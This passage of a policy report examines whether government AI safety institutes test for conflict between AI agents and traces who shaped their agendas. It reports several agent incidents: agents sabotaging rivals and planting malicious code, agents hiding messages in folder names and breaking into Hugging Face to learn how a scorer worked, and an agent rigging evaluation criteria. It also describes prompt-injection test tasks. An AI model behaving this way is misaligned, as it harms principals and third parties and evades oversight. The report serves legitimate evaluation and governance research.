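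The company would also need a criterion for acceptable risk. The Code's default is a set of tiers based on capabilities, to which a company may add propensities. For risks outside the compulsory four, it may use another criterion if tiers don't suit the risk. It could decide, for example, that its purchasing agent must sabotage other agents in fewer than 1 in 1,000 negotiations. If it ran *n* simulated negotiations and saw no sabotage, it could rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% level only if

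0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which takes 2,995 negotiations. These would be informative only if the simulated opponents resembled the real ones.

Monitoring after release may be a more practical way to find conflict. Signatories must gather information about a model's propensities and effects once it is on the market, and a company that runs its own AI products must monitor the model inside them. A company whose shopping assistants kept cancelling each other's bookings could notice this in its records. The Code also gives "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents" as an example of a safeguard, including ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and incident-monitoring tools. Like NIST's work on identity, these would help people trace a dispute but would not necessarily prevent it.

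### What the AI Office can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

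The AI Office enforces the Act, so leaving out a test for conflict would not automatically lead to a penalty. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026.

Of these powers, the simplest and most useful for conflict between agents may be the AI Office's ability to ask a signatory why it decided that such conflict wasn't a systemic risk. A signatory's report must describe how it identified systemic risks, and a weak answer could justify a closer look at the model.

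The AI Office would need more than the minimum report to judge a conflict evaluation. Signatories must provide all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 2% of simulated negotiations ended in sabotage, the chance that five transcripts would include one of them is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

The Code partly solves this problem by requiring companies to include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk and to provide additional random samples if the AI Office asks. But EU law protects confidential information in these reports, so the public may never learn whether a company has tested for conflict between agents.

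### The AI Office's own evaluations

The AI Office has also sought contractors to help it assess models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender with six lots. Five cover particular risks, namely the Code's four compulsory ones and "sociotechnical risks". The AI Office wants contractors on these five lots to organise workshops, produce risk scenarios and thresholds, and develop new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, according to its tender notice (the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

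None of the five lots is specifically about conflict between agents, although "sociotechnical" is broad enough to include it. In answering a question about AI agents, the European Commission mentions a lot for evaluating agents' safety and security, presumably the sixth. It is unclear from this description whether contractors would test agents together. The Commission also calls its regulatory thinking on agents preliminary.

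Since the tools are private, the Commission could be developing a test for conflict between agents that outsiders don't know about. The best public evidence of how the AI Office tests agents comes from its work with the International Network.

### The joint exercise of 2025

The International Network published the first results of its third joint exercise in July 2025, alongside a meeting in Vancouver, and the full report in January 2026. The two earlier exercises took place in San Francisco in November 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, and the Paris exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

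Nine members took part: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States belongs to the network but isn't among the participants, although the testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark. Their main aim was to improve methods for testing agents, and they did not name the models. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe two strands:

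| | Information leaks and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Models tested as agents | A (larger, closed) and B (smaller, open) | E and F (both open) |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 40 from Cybench and 79 from Intercode |
| Attempts at each task | 1 | 10 |
| Main measure | Whether the agent acted safely | Whether the agent solved the task |

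The first strand used English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks came from a malicious user, who might ask the agent to find a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a third party. Other harmless requests were ambiguous or had a hidden danger, such as a request to send information to someone who shares a name with another contact.

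Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with an average of 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35%, with an average of 23%. The best result in an earlier exercise was about 99%, though that exercise used conversational tasks and different models. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or was technically unable to complete one of the ambiguous tasks, so a failure did not always mean that the agent had done harm.

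People and two other models, C and D, judged every transcript. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that C disagreed with the human verdict in about 23% of cases on average and D in about 28%. In most languages the models were more lenient than the people, but in Mandarin both were stricter.

The AI Office, AISI and the Australian participants ran the cybersecurity tests, in which an agent tries to find hidden text by exploiting weaknesses in software. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process made almost no difference.

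Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced one model's performance. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their statistical analysis but as Model F in their list of key findings. The detailed results support E, where the average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings and the number of distinct actions the model tried more than doubled.

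### Did any agent face an opponent?

No agent in either strand faced another agent with its own objectives. In the first strand, an agent handled a user's request with simulated tools and sometimes encountered a planted instruction. The instruction represented an attacker, but it was fixed text that could not respond to the agent. In the second strand, an agent worked on a puzzle with no opponent. Models C and D read each transcript only after the agent had finished, so they did not interact with it.

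In some of the original benchmarks, a language model imitated the tools and made up their replies. Seah and colleagues replaced that model with handwritten code, because its replies varied from run to run, which would have made languages harder to compare. The change made the first strand even less interactive. A conflict evaluation can't avoid variation between runs, because it needs an opponent that reacts.

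Adding an opponent would have been technically simple. The testers could have replaced a simulated email tool with a second agent, acting for a supplier, and given the two agents different price limits. But it would have greatly increased the amount of work. Two models in nine languages make 18 versions of an agent, which produced 18 × 156 = 2,808 transcripts. If every version met every other version and a copy of itself, there would be

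18 × 19 / 2 = 171

pairings, and 26,676 transcripts for the same number of tasks. People would have to read many of these in two languages. In practice, the network could choose a few important pairings, such as two companies' agents negotiating in English, and leave the rest.

### Lessons for testing agents together

The exercise still shows what could go wrong in a conflict evaluation. One danger is relying on a model as the judge. Suppose 2% of encounters involve sabotage, and the judge misclassifies 23% of all transcripts, hostile and peaceful alike. It would report sabotage in

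0.02 × 0.77 + 0.98 × 0.23 = 24%

of encounters, twelve times the true rate. The judges in the exercise were usually too lenient, so they might instead miss much of the sabotage. Either way, people would have to check a good sample of the verdicts.

An agent can also appear safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. The Canadian participants found that Model B was better at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English, by 8 percentage points. It seemed less able to follow planted instructions in Farsi, and its tools failed more often, so it left many harmful tasks unfinished. The participants don't think it was more safety-conscious in Farsi, and they expect models to become less safe in the language as their command of it improves. In a conflict evaluation, an agent that tries to sabotage a rival but can't work the software may likewise appear peaceful. Evaluators should therefore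 record attempts as well as successes, and check that the agent can carry out the hostile action when told to.

Results also varied between attempts at the same task. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and the same was true of Model E for 39 tasks. Running ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty in their overall success rates, but a single attempt would have been misleading for about half of the tasks. The variation could be greater with two agents, because a slightly different opening message might change every later move by both.

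Some agents recognised that they were in a simulation. One agent, asked to create a false identity and apply for an American social security number, complied but described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. In the English tests, Seah and colleagues noticed this awareness at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. They recommend more realistic tools. Realism would matter at least as much in a conflict evaluation, since an agent may threaten an opponent more readily if it believes nobody will be hurt.

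When the testers removed the tool for running Python code, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead. Similar workarounds could affect tests of conflict between agents. An evaluator might compare encounters with and without a messaging tool to learn whether agents fight less when they can talk. The comparison would fail if agents without the tool left each other notes in a shared file, much as AISI's agents did on GitHub in July 2026.

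### The network since 2025

The network met again in Seoul in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the network's first guidance on best practice for independent evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make evaluations comparable, draw out a model's best performance and keep track of results. Members plan to work next on other common problems in evaluation, with particular attention to "agentic capabilities". AISI's account of the meeting does not mention a fourth joint exercise or conflict between agents.

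Individual members also published advice for evaluators around this time. The Singaporean institute discussed how to test whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them, and recommended realistic test environments and metrics that capture both the result and how an agent reached it. Of the new publications, this is the closest to what a conflict evaluation needs, because a system can contain several agents and an agent that closed a deal by making threats would pass a test that measured only the deal. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on biological weapons.

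### Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Japan

The Singaporean and South Korean institutes jointly ran a smaller test of agents. Werner (2026), in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*, reported on 29 January that it examined whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, even when nobody is attacking them. The Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* page describes 12 tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. The agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled data while doing it.

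The two institutes measured how carefully agents handle data, and their published summary doesn't describe any contest between agents. A leak can harm a principal even when the agent that receives the data isn't hostile. Their result would still be useful in a test of negotiation, where an agent that reveals its principal's price limit gives the other side an advantage.

In the 2025 exercise, the South Korean institute also studied how a model's size and temperature affect its safety. Larger models generally passed more tasks than smaller ones, with one exception in the fraud tests. Temperature made no significant difference to Model A. Even if larger models are safer when they work alone, this doesn't show that they will be safer with each other. A more capable agent may refuse more harmful requests from its user and still bargain harder against another user's agent.

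The Canadian institute mainly contributed the work on Farsi to the exercise. The Japanese institute translated tasks, assessed transcripts in Japanese and helped to check the English assessments. None of this work involved agents with opposing objectives. This absence is weak evidence about the institutes' separate research, though, because a joint exercise covers only what its members agreed to study together.

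Singapore has also issued a governance framework for agentic AI, and Singapore AISI has posted *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* on its website. Neither document is a test of how agents behave in a conflict.

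## Did groups that work on AI conflict shape these agendas?

Two non-profit groups, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, have tried for years to interest researchers and governments in conflict between AI systems. The foundation probably influenced how some official bodies describe the risks of interacting agents. Its researchers spoke to members of what became the British institute in 2023, the Australian report cites its work, and the EU's Code of Practice lists the same three failures as the foundation's main report. But there is little evidence that either group persuaded a government institute to study conflict in particular, and almost none that they influenced the American institute at all.

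### Two groups with different aims

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that wants to prevent suffering on a very large scale. In 2020 one of its researchers, Jesse Clifton, published an agenda on cooperation and conflict between very capable AI systems. The agenda covers why such systems might fail to settle a dispute peacefully, with a focus on threats and on commitments that an agent cannot take back.

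A small example shows why commitments matter. Suppose one agent can destroy $100 of another's stock at a cost to itself of $20, and it demands $60 to leave the stock alone. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat only costs the first agent more money, so a target that expects it to think again will refuse. But if the target believes there is a probability *q* that the punishment is automatic, paying is cheaper when

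100*q* ≥ 60

or when *q* is at least 0.6. The first agent could therefore gain by running a program that punishes every refusal. The target could equally run a program that never pays. If the two programs meet, the target loses $100 and the other agent loses $20, although both would have been better off if nobody had made a threat.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with broader interests, started in 2021 with a $15 million donation from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a philanthropic funder. It funds research and also does its own. Its *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) describes two strands of work, one on avoiding the risks that arise when advanced agents interact and the other on building AI tools that help people cooperate.

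The two groups overlap, and Clifton was affiliated with both when he worked on the foundation's main report. But an official who became interested in price-fixing algorithms because of the foundation would not necessarily have picked up the centre's concern with threats.

### The report of February 2025

The foundation's main report, by Hammond and colleagues, has 44 authors from 30 organisations, mostly universities. Seven list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, only Clifton lists the Center on Long-Term Risk, and none lists a government AI institute. Clifton led the section on conflict with two Google DeepMind researchers, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, so even that section was not solely the work of the conflict groups.

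The Cooperative AI Foundation meant its report to reach governments. Its announcement, *New Report*, offers the work to policymakers as a basis for dealing with these risks.

Hammond and colleagues object that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with each other. They want tests of how well models cooperate, and of whether dangerous abilities such as manipulation appear or grow when several agents work together. They also want open-ended simulations, and studies of how well the simulations match real use.

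Competing developers may need to test their agents together but hesitate to share commercially sensitive information. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help through their safety institutes. They also want the institutes to exchange intelligence about security weaknesses. In their discussion of governance, they do not ask the institutes to run conflict evaluations themselves.

The research directions they suggest may also have steered institutes towards studying collusion. For collusion, their overview lists ways to detect it, ways to reduce it, and studies of how it affects safety measures. For conflict, it lists mostly remedies, such as ways for agents to establish trust. A government body that tests models would find it easier to design an experiment from the collusion list.

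### What would count as evidence of influence

The strongest evidence of influence would be a statement from an institute that it took up a subject because of one of these groups. Joint projects or shared funding would be nearly as strong, because both sides must agree on what is worth doing. Someone who moved from a group to an institute could have brought the group's ideas along, but might also have left to pursue other interests.

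A citation shows that someone knew of a work, which is a long way from showing that the work changed their plans. Shared vocabulary is informative only if the words are unusual. "Multi-agent system" is not, since computer scientists have used the term for decades. Timing is the weakest evidence in favour of influence, but it can rule an explanation out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The Center on Long-Term Risk publishes its agenda |
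| 2023 | Foundation researchers talk to members of the British taskforce that became AISI |
| October 2024 | AISI invites research on how agents interact |
| January 2025 | The US institute describes how to test for agent hijacking |
| February 2025 | Hammond and colleagues publish their report |
| May 2025 | AISI publishes its research agenda |
| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
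| January 2026 | CAISI asks about threats to multi-agent systems |
| July 2026 | Agents in AISI's and OpenAI's tests cooperate without permission |
| August 2026 | The Australian institute releases its first publication |

### Contact with the British institute

Hammond and colleagues say that the foundation organised their report after "preliminary discussions" with members of the British taskforce in 2023. This is the best evidence of contact between either group and a government institute, and it suggests that AISI probably knew of the foundation's work when it took up the subject. But only the foundation's side has described the talks, and it doesn't say who approached whom or whether conflict came up. The taskforce may have encouraged the foundation to write the report, in which case some of the influence ran from the government to the foundation.

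There is no direct funding link. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* names the backers of AISI's Alignment Project, and the foundation is not among them. But Christian Schroeder de Witt, who led the 2025 report's section on security, had both a UK government grant and funding from the foundation.

The Alignment Project does cover some of the same fields. They include economics and game theory, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Both are useful for studying failed bargains, but AISI has another use for game theory in its research on debate.

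That research is also a likely source of AISI's interest in collusion. Geoffrey Irving, later AISI's chief scientist, was the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate as a safety method. Debate fails if the two systems cooperate to mislead the judge, just as monitoring fails if an agent and its monitor cooperate. Hammond and colleagues discuss both problems and cite Irving's paper. AISI would therefore have had a reason to study collusion even if the foundation had not existed.

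The dates fit either explanation. AISI's call for research on interacting agents came four months before the foundation's report but about a year after the talks. The research agenda came only 11 weeks after the report, which left little time for the report to change AISI's plans unless its staff had seen drafts.

The foundation has continued to seek out policymakers in London. In December 2025 it hosted a reception at the House of Lords for speakers at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI governance. At the conference it argued that governments and companies need to monitor groups of agents as well as individual ones. It gave market crashes and military conflicts as examples of how incidents could escalate.

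The foundation may well have strengthened AISI's interest in interacting agents. The case that the groups influenced its research on conflict is much weaker, because AISI's agenda covers collusion and unstable markets but not conflict.

### A different British agency

The Cooperative AI Foundation has closer ties to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. On 11 June 2026 the two joined Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind to offer up to $10 million for research on large groups of agents that serve different principals. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the fund. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists two sizes of grant, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million.

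Applicants can propose work in four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces;
- the science of how networks of agents behave and fail;
- the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitments;
- ways to monitor and control groups of agents.

The call, published by Schmidt Sciences, lists three papers as its inspiration: one from Google DeepMind, one from ARIA, and the foundation's 2025 report. It also lists 13 earlier works that these papers build on, including Clifton's 2020 agenda. This is a documented but weak connection between the Center on Long-Term Risk and a programme that a government body helped to launch.

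The call gives conflict less prominence than one might expect. The descriptions of its four research areas use the word "collusion" three times but never use "conflict". Several topics are closely related to conflict, though, including dispute resolution, credible commitments, defences against threats, and how an agent's propensity to cooperate or defect affects the whole group. The partners' reasons also vary. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) cites sudden bursts of economic activity and new security problems as examples of what could go wrong.

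The foundation co-wrote a long research agenda that rarely mentions conflict, so an institute could take up many of the foundation's ideas and still study mostly collusion. This makes AISI's silence on conflict harder to interpret.

AISI is not a partner in the fund, although ARIA and Schmidt Sciences, which both support its Alignment Project, could have brought it in. AISI may have considered the subject a low priority or thought its own grants were enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* says Schmidt Sciences manages the call and applicants should hear the results in autumn 2026. The partners do not appear to have announced any winners by the end of November, so it is too early to tell how much of the money will go to research on conflict.

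### The American institute

The American institute's work on agents started from cybersecurity. The institute published its post on hijacking a month before Hammond and colleagues' report, so the report can't have prompted the post. CAISI's later questions extend the same concern with attackers and compromised software to multi-agent systems. Neither group is among the known respondents to those questions.

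CAISI's regular contacts also suggest that security work shaped its agenda. According to the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI work with it and CAISI to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' systems. Engineers who do this work regularly would soon ask what happens when a hijacked agent can send messages to other agents.

There is one personal connection, Elham Tabassi, who was the US AI Safety Institute's chief technology officer before she moved to the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. In 2026 she contributed to the foundation's memo on governing interacting agents, which grew out of a workshop with Brookings. She may have brought a government perspective to the foundation's work, but that can't explain what CAISI did after she left.

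CAISI's security mandate is enough to explain its interest in groups of agents, and there is no sign that groups that study AI conflict steered its work towards that subject. Informal influence is still possible, since an official can read a report without mentioning it.

### The wording of the European Code

The EU's Code is the best evidence that groups that work on AI conflict influenced how these agendas treat conflict in particular, because it lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict together, as Hammond and colleagues do. The Commission published the final text five months after their report.

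How much this shows depends on how often drafters would choose the same words by chance. Suppose a reader initially puts the probability that the drafters drew on the report at 20%. Suppose also that all three terms would appear with a probability of 60% if they did and 10% if they didn't. Once the reader has seen the terms, the probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

If the Code had mentioned only collusion, an old term in competition law, there might have been a 40% chance that the drafters would have used it without the report. The same calculation would then give 27%. The inputs are guesses, but they show why the combination of terms matters more than any one of them.

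Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford and Harvard, contributed to the conflict section of the 2025 report. She was also one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's chapter on safety and security, so she could have carried ideas from the report into the Code.

The wording may not have come from the report. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the drafting, and any of them could have suggested it. The drafters also published versions in November and December 2024, before the report came out, and a third in March 2025. If the December version already mentioned conflict, the published report wasn't the source, although Reuel or another participant could have known the report's categories before publication.

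The foundation's staff wrote an article praising the Code after it was drafted, so the article is not evidence that they influenced the drafting.

The foundation's network probably helped get conflict into the Code. The effect on testing is small so far, because companies have to test for conflict only if they judge it part of a systemic risk.

### Citations in the Australian report

The foundation's report by Hammond and colleagues is number 64 of the 104 references in the Australian report by Reid and colleagues. The references seem to be listed in the order the text first cites them, and number 64 falls among studies of collusion. If the foundation's report had inspired the whole framework, it would probably appear much earlier.

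At least 14 other entries in the list name someone who also contributed to the 2025 report. This overlap is weak evidence of a close relationship, because the report's 44 contributors include many of the best-known researchers in the field, and almost any survey of interacting agents would cite several of them. The list contains no separate work by the Center on Long-Term Risk.

One entry, a study of how well agents built on language models handle mixed-motive situations, is directly relevant to conflict evaluations. Its first author, Chandler Smith, also worked on the 2025 report and gave the foundation as his affiliation. Reid and colleagues therefore knew of at least one experiment that comes close to testing for conflict and has ties to the foundation.

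The Australian report's vocabulary suggests that it borrowed selectively from the foundation's report. Both discuss collusion and unequal information, and "destabilising dynamics" is a risk factor in the foundation's report and a failure mode in the Australian one. But the Australian report leaves out conflict. The phrase "conflict or collusion" in the department's web summary may come from the foundation's categories, or it may just be ordinary wording.

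The report's acknowledgements don't suggest any direct involvement. Reid and colleagues thank 14 people for feedback or advice on industry practice, and none of them co-wrote the 2025 report. The Australian government funded the work as a follow-up to Gradient Institute's earlier study of agents inside one organisation. The simplest explanation for the choice of subject is that the earlier study had left out agents that deal with other organisations.

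Britain may also have influenced the choice, though not through its agreement with Australia to share information on AI risks and testing. That agreement, described in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), dates from 25 May 2026, and the report's reference list shows that Gradient Institute was already consulting sources by mid-March. The two institutes may have discussed the subject earlier, and Reid and colleagues cite AISI's study of 177,000 agent tools.

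### The International AI Safety Report

Reid and colleagues mention a more prominent source, the International AI Safety Report 2026, when they explain why interacting agents matter for safety. The report is an assessment by more than 100 experts, backed by over 30 countries, including Australia. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code. AISI hosts the report's secretariat, but the experts decide its content.

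According to Reid and colleagues, the second edition covers AI agents in much more depth than the first. It warns that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails, and that interactions between agents introduce further risks. As they describe it, the warning about interactions is general, so it would support research on collusion or on errors that spread from agent to agent as much as research on conflict.

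The first edition came out in January 2025, just before the foundation's report, and the second in February 2026, so the foundation could have contributed to the change. But companies also began to use agents much more widely in the same period, which the experts could hardly have ignored.

In Australia's case, the foundation's work was one of many sources for a framework on interacting agents. There is little sign that the work made the Australian institute more interested in conflict.

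### Other reasons to study interacting agents

Institutes could have become interested in groups of agents for at least four reasons that have nothing to do with the conflict groups:

| Explanation | What it explains best | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Security research | CAISI's questions about attacks, AISI's work on hidden messages | The EU's reference to conflict |
| Experience with automated trading | AISI's interest in unstable markets, Australia's interest in price collusion | CAISI's focus on hijacking |
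| Commercial use of agents | NIST's standards initiative, Australia's focus on dealings between companies | AISI's concern with agents that evade their overseers |
| The incidents of 2026 | AISI's new controls on its own tests | Anything published in 2025 |

Security has the most political support. When Britain and Australia signed their agreement, the British AI minister singled out cyber security as an area of fast-moving risk, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. An institute proposing to study how attacks spread between agents can easily connect the work to that priority, but it would have to explain more if it proposed to study how two loyal agents come to sabotage each other.

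Financial regulators worried about interacting programs long before language models existed. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, while automated traders traded with each other at high speed. Reid and colleagues cite a study of the crash, as do Hammond and colleagues. An official who mentions unstable markets could have got the idea from the foundation's report or from a textbook on financial regulation.

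Commercial use of agents is probably the most important reason for Australia's agenda. Reid and colleagues begin their argument by observing that organisations already use agents, which are starting to deal with other companies' agents.

The incidents of July 2026 came too late to explain most of the official documents. They happened more than a year after AISI published its agenda and only weeks before the Australian report. They may have a larger effect on what the institutes do next, but they mostly involved agents that cooperated, so they are more likely to strengthen work on collusion than on conflict.

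These explanations don't rule out influence by the foundation. A government may take an interest in agents because companies have started using them, then borrow terms from the most convenient report. But worrying about attackers, crashes and price-fixing gives an institute little reason to study conflict between loyal agents. The conflict groups had the most to add on that topic, so their influence should be easiest to see there, but it is missing apart from a few words in the European Code.

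### The memo of September 2026

The foundation has since asked for conflict tests explicitly. On 2 September 2026 it published a memo based on the workshop with Brookings, which had brought together 40 experts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises five proposals:

- give agents standard identities so that people can trace their actions;
- test how agents behave with other systems, including for conflict, collusion and hostile influence;
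- monitor agents continuously and contain problems automatically;
- set up ways to report incidents before they spread;
- use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

The second proposal goes further than the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, which recommends sandbox tests with several interacting agents. An institute could meet that earlier recommendation by testing agents that all pursue the same goal, but this would not satisfy the second proposal.

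The first proposal is closest to what governments are already doing, since NIST began work on agent identity months before the memo came out. If NIST continues that work, it will be hard to tell whether the memo made any difference. A government programme on conflict tests would be much better evidence of influence, because no institute has announced one.

The Cooperative AI Foundation presented the proposals at an online seminar on 10 September. Its *When AI Agents Meet* lists Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee that drafts technical standards for the AI Act, among the speakers. His participation may give the foundation another way to influence European rules. None of the listed speakers came from a government AI institute. One represented the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which is separate from the Singaporean government's institute.

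No government institute seems to have replied publicly to the memo by the end of November. Three months is a short time for a government to respond, and officials have no duty to answer a charity's proposals.

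## Should government institutes run conflict evaluations?

Government institutes have good reason to run a few conflict evaluations, but not yet a large programme. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other. It used only Anthropic's models, so it can't show how agents from rival companies would behave. An institute with access to several companies' models could test this. However, nobody knows how well such tests predict behaviour in ordinary use, and testing every pair of models is expensive.

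### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment. In each episode, researchers started three copies of one Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each copy to rewrite the same Python server software in a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript. The software ran on a fourth machine. The copies did not know about each other at the start. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model, each lasting up to four hours.

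Every model soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose and responded with sabotage. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

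This was a conflict in the sense used for conflict evaluations. The three agents kept overwriting the server, which made it useless to all of them, and they could have stopped to ask a person which language to use.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: one agent won by force by locking the others out, all but one agent gave up, the agents reached a truce, or the conflict never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

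The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some episodes one agent locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. An evaluator who recorded only how each episode ended would miss these attacks. Anthropic also warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

A truce may not serve the agents' principals either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to decide which language performed best. In one episode, the Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. If three companies had sent these agents, two of them would have paid for work that their agents agreed to drop. A conflict evaluation therefore also has to record what each principal received.

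### What a government body could add

Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less uniformly than the ones it tested, partly because they won't all be Claude. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected together. Agents built by different companies might avoid doing that, or they might misread each other more often.

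AISI can obtain models from several rival developers, while a developer would struggle to get its competitors' unreleased models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

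That access is fragile, though. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, and Anthropic did not supply Mythos 5.1. British officials played down the likely effect, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But AISI depends on voluntary agreements, so it could easily have only one model of a pair. CAISI, which has agreements with five developers, is better placed for now.

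Once companies have released their models, anyone can test them together. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes a hackathon project that tested nine models from companies including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each agent had a secret token and a bug to fix, and 24 other agents on a forum offered help in exchange for the token. The agents gave away the token in 15% of 181 trials, compared with 2% on an ordinary forum. The project measured how easily a group can exploit an agent, not conflict between agents, but it shows that outsiders can build such tests. An institute adds most when it tests models before release, while their developers can still change them.

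Another reason for governments to get involved is that it can be unclear who is responsible when agents conflict. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent run on different companies' models and sabotage each other, each developer can blame the other, and neither can easily reproduce the dispute alone. Schmidt Sciences expects market forces to solve some problems with interacting agents but others to "fall through the gaps". The gap is clearest in what Reid and colleagues call open environments, where nobody is responsible for testing agents together.

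### What tests of single agents miss

Reid and colleagues argue that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and Solomon repeats the point in her advice to Australian businesses. In an example from Anthropic, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for instance in hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and only facts known to single agents revealed the better one. An agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models between 17% and 36%, over 400 episodes per model. The agents had the same aim, so these failures weren't conflict, but tests of single agents would have missed them.

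*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which Anderson wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that current evaluations do not measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. With each major model, developers publish a system card, which describes the model's capabilities and risks. Apart from some basic tests of Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation Anderson found in these cards in August 2026 was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents compete to make money.

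The best-known group failure of 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack. In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all used the same store of software packages. One agent noticed that it could create folders there and use the folder names as messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

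Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They worked out how to generate the "flag", the piece of data that proves success, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they hadn't earned. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

Anderson calls this unsanctioned coordination, and puts AISI's incident that month in the same category. The agents had a common aim, and the victims were Hugging Face and OpenAI. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR did find friction between agents. One discovered that another had overwritten its files despite a "HOLD" notice, and suspected someone reckless or malicious. After another agent accidentally posted under the wrong name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.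 But these agents still wanted the same result, so their disputes were miscoordination.

The attack therefore supports testing agents in groups but gives little reason to test for conflict in particular. However, Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger and gives an example of how training can encourage conflict. After Anthropic trained Claude partly to resist hostile agents, the model lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8.

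### National security and severe harm

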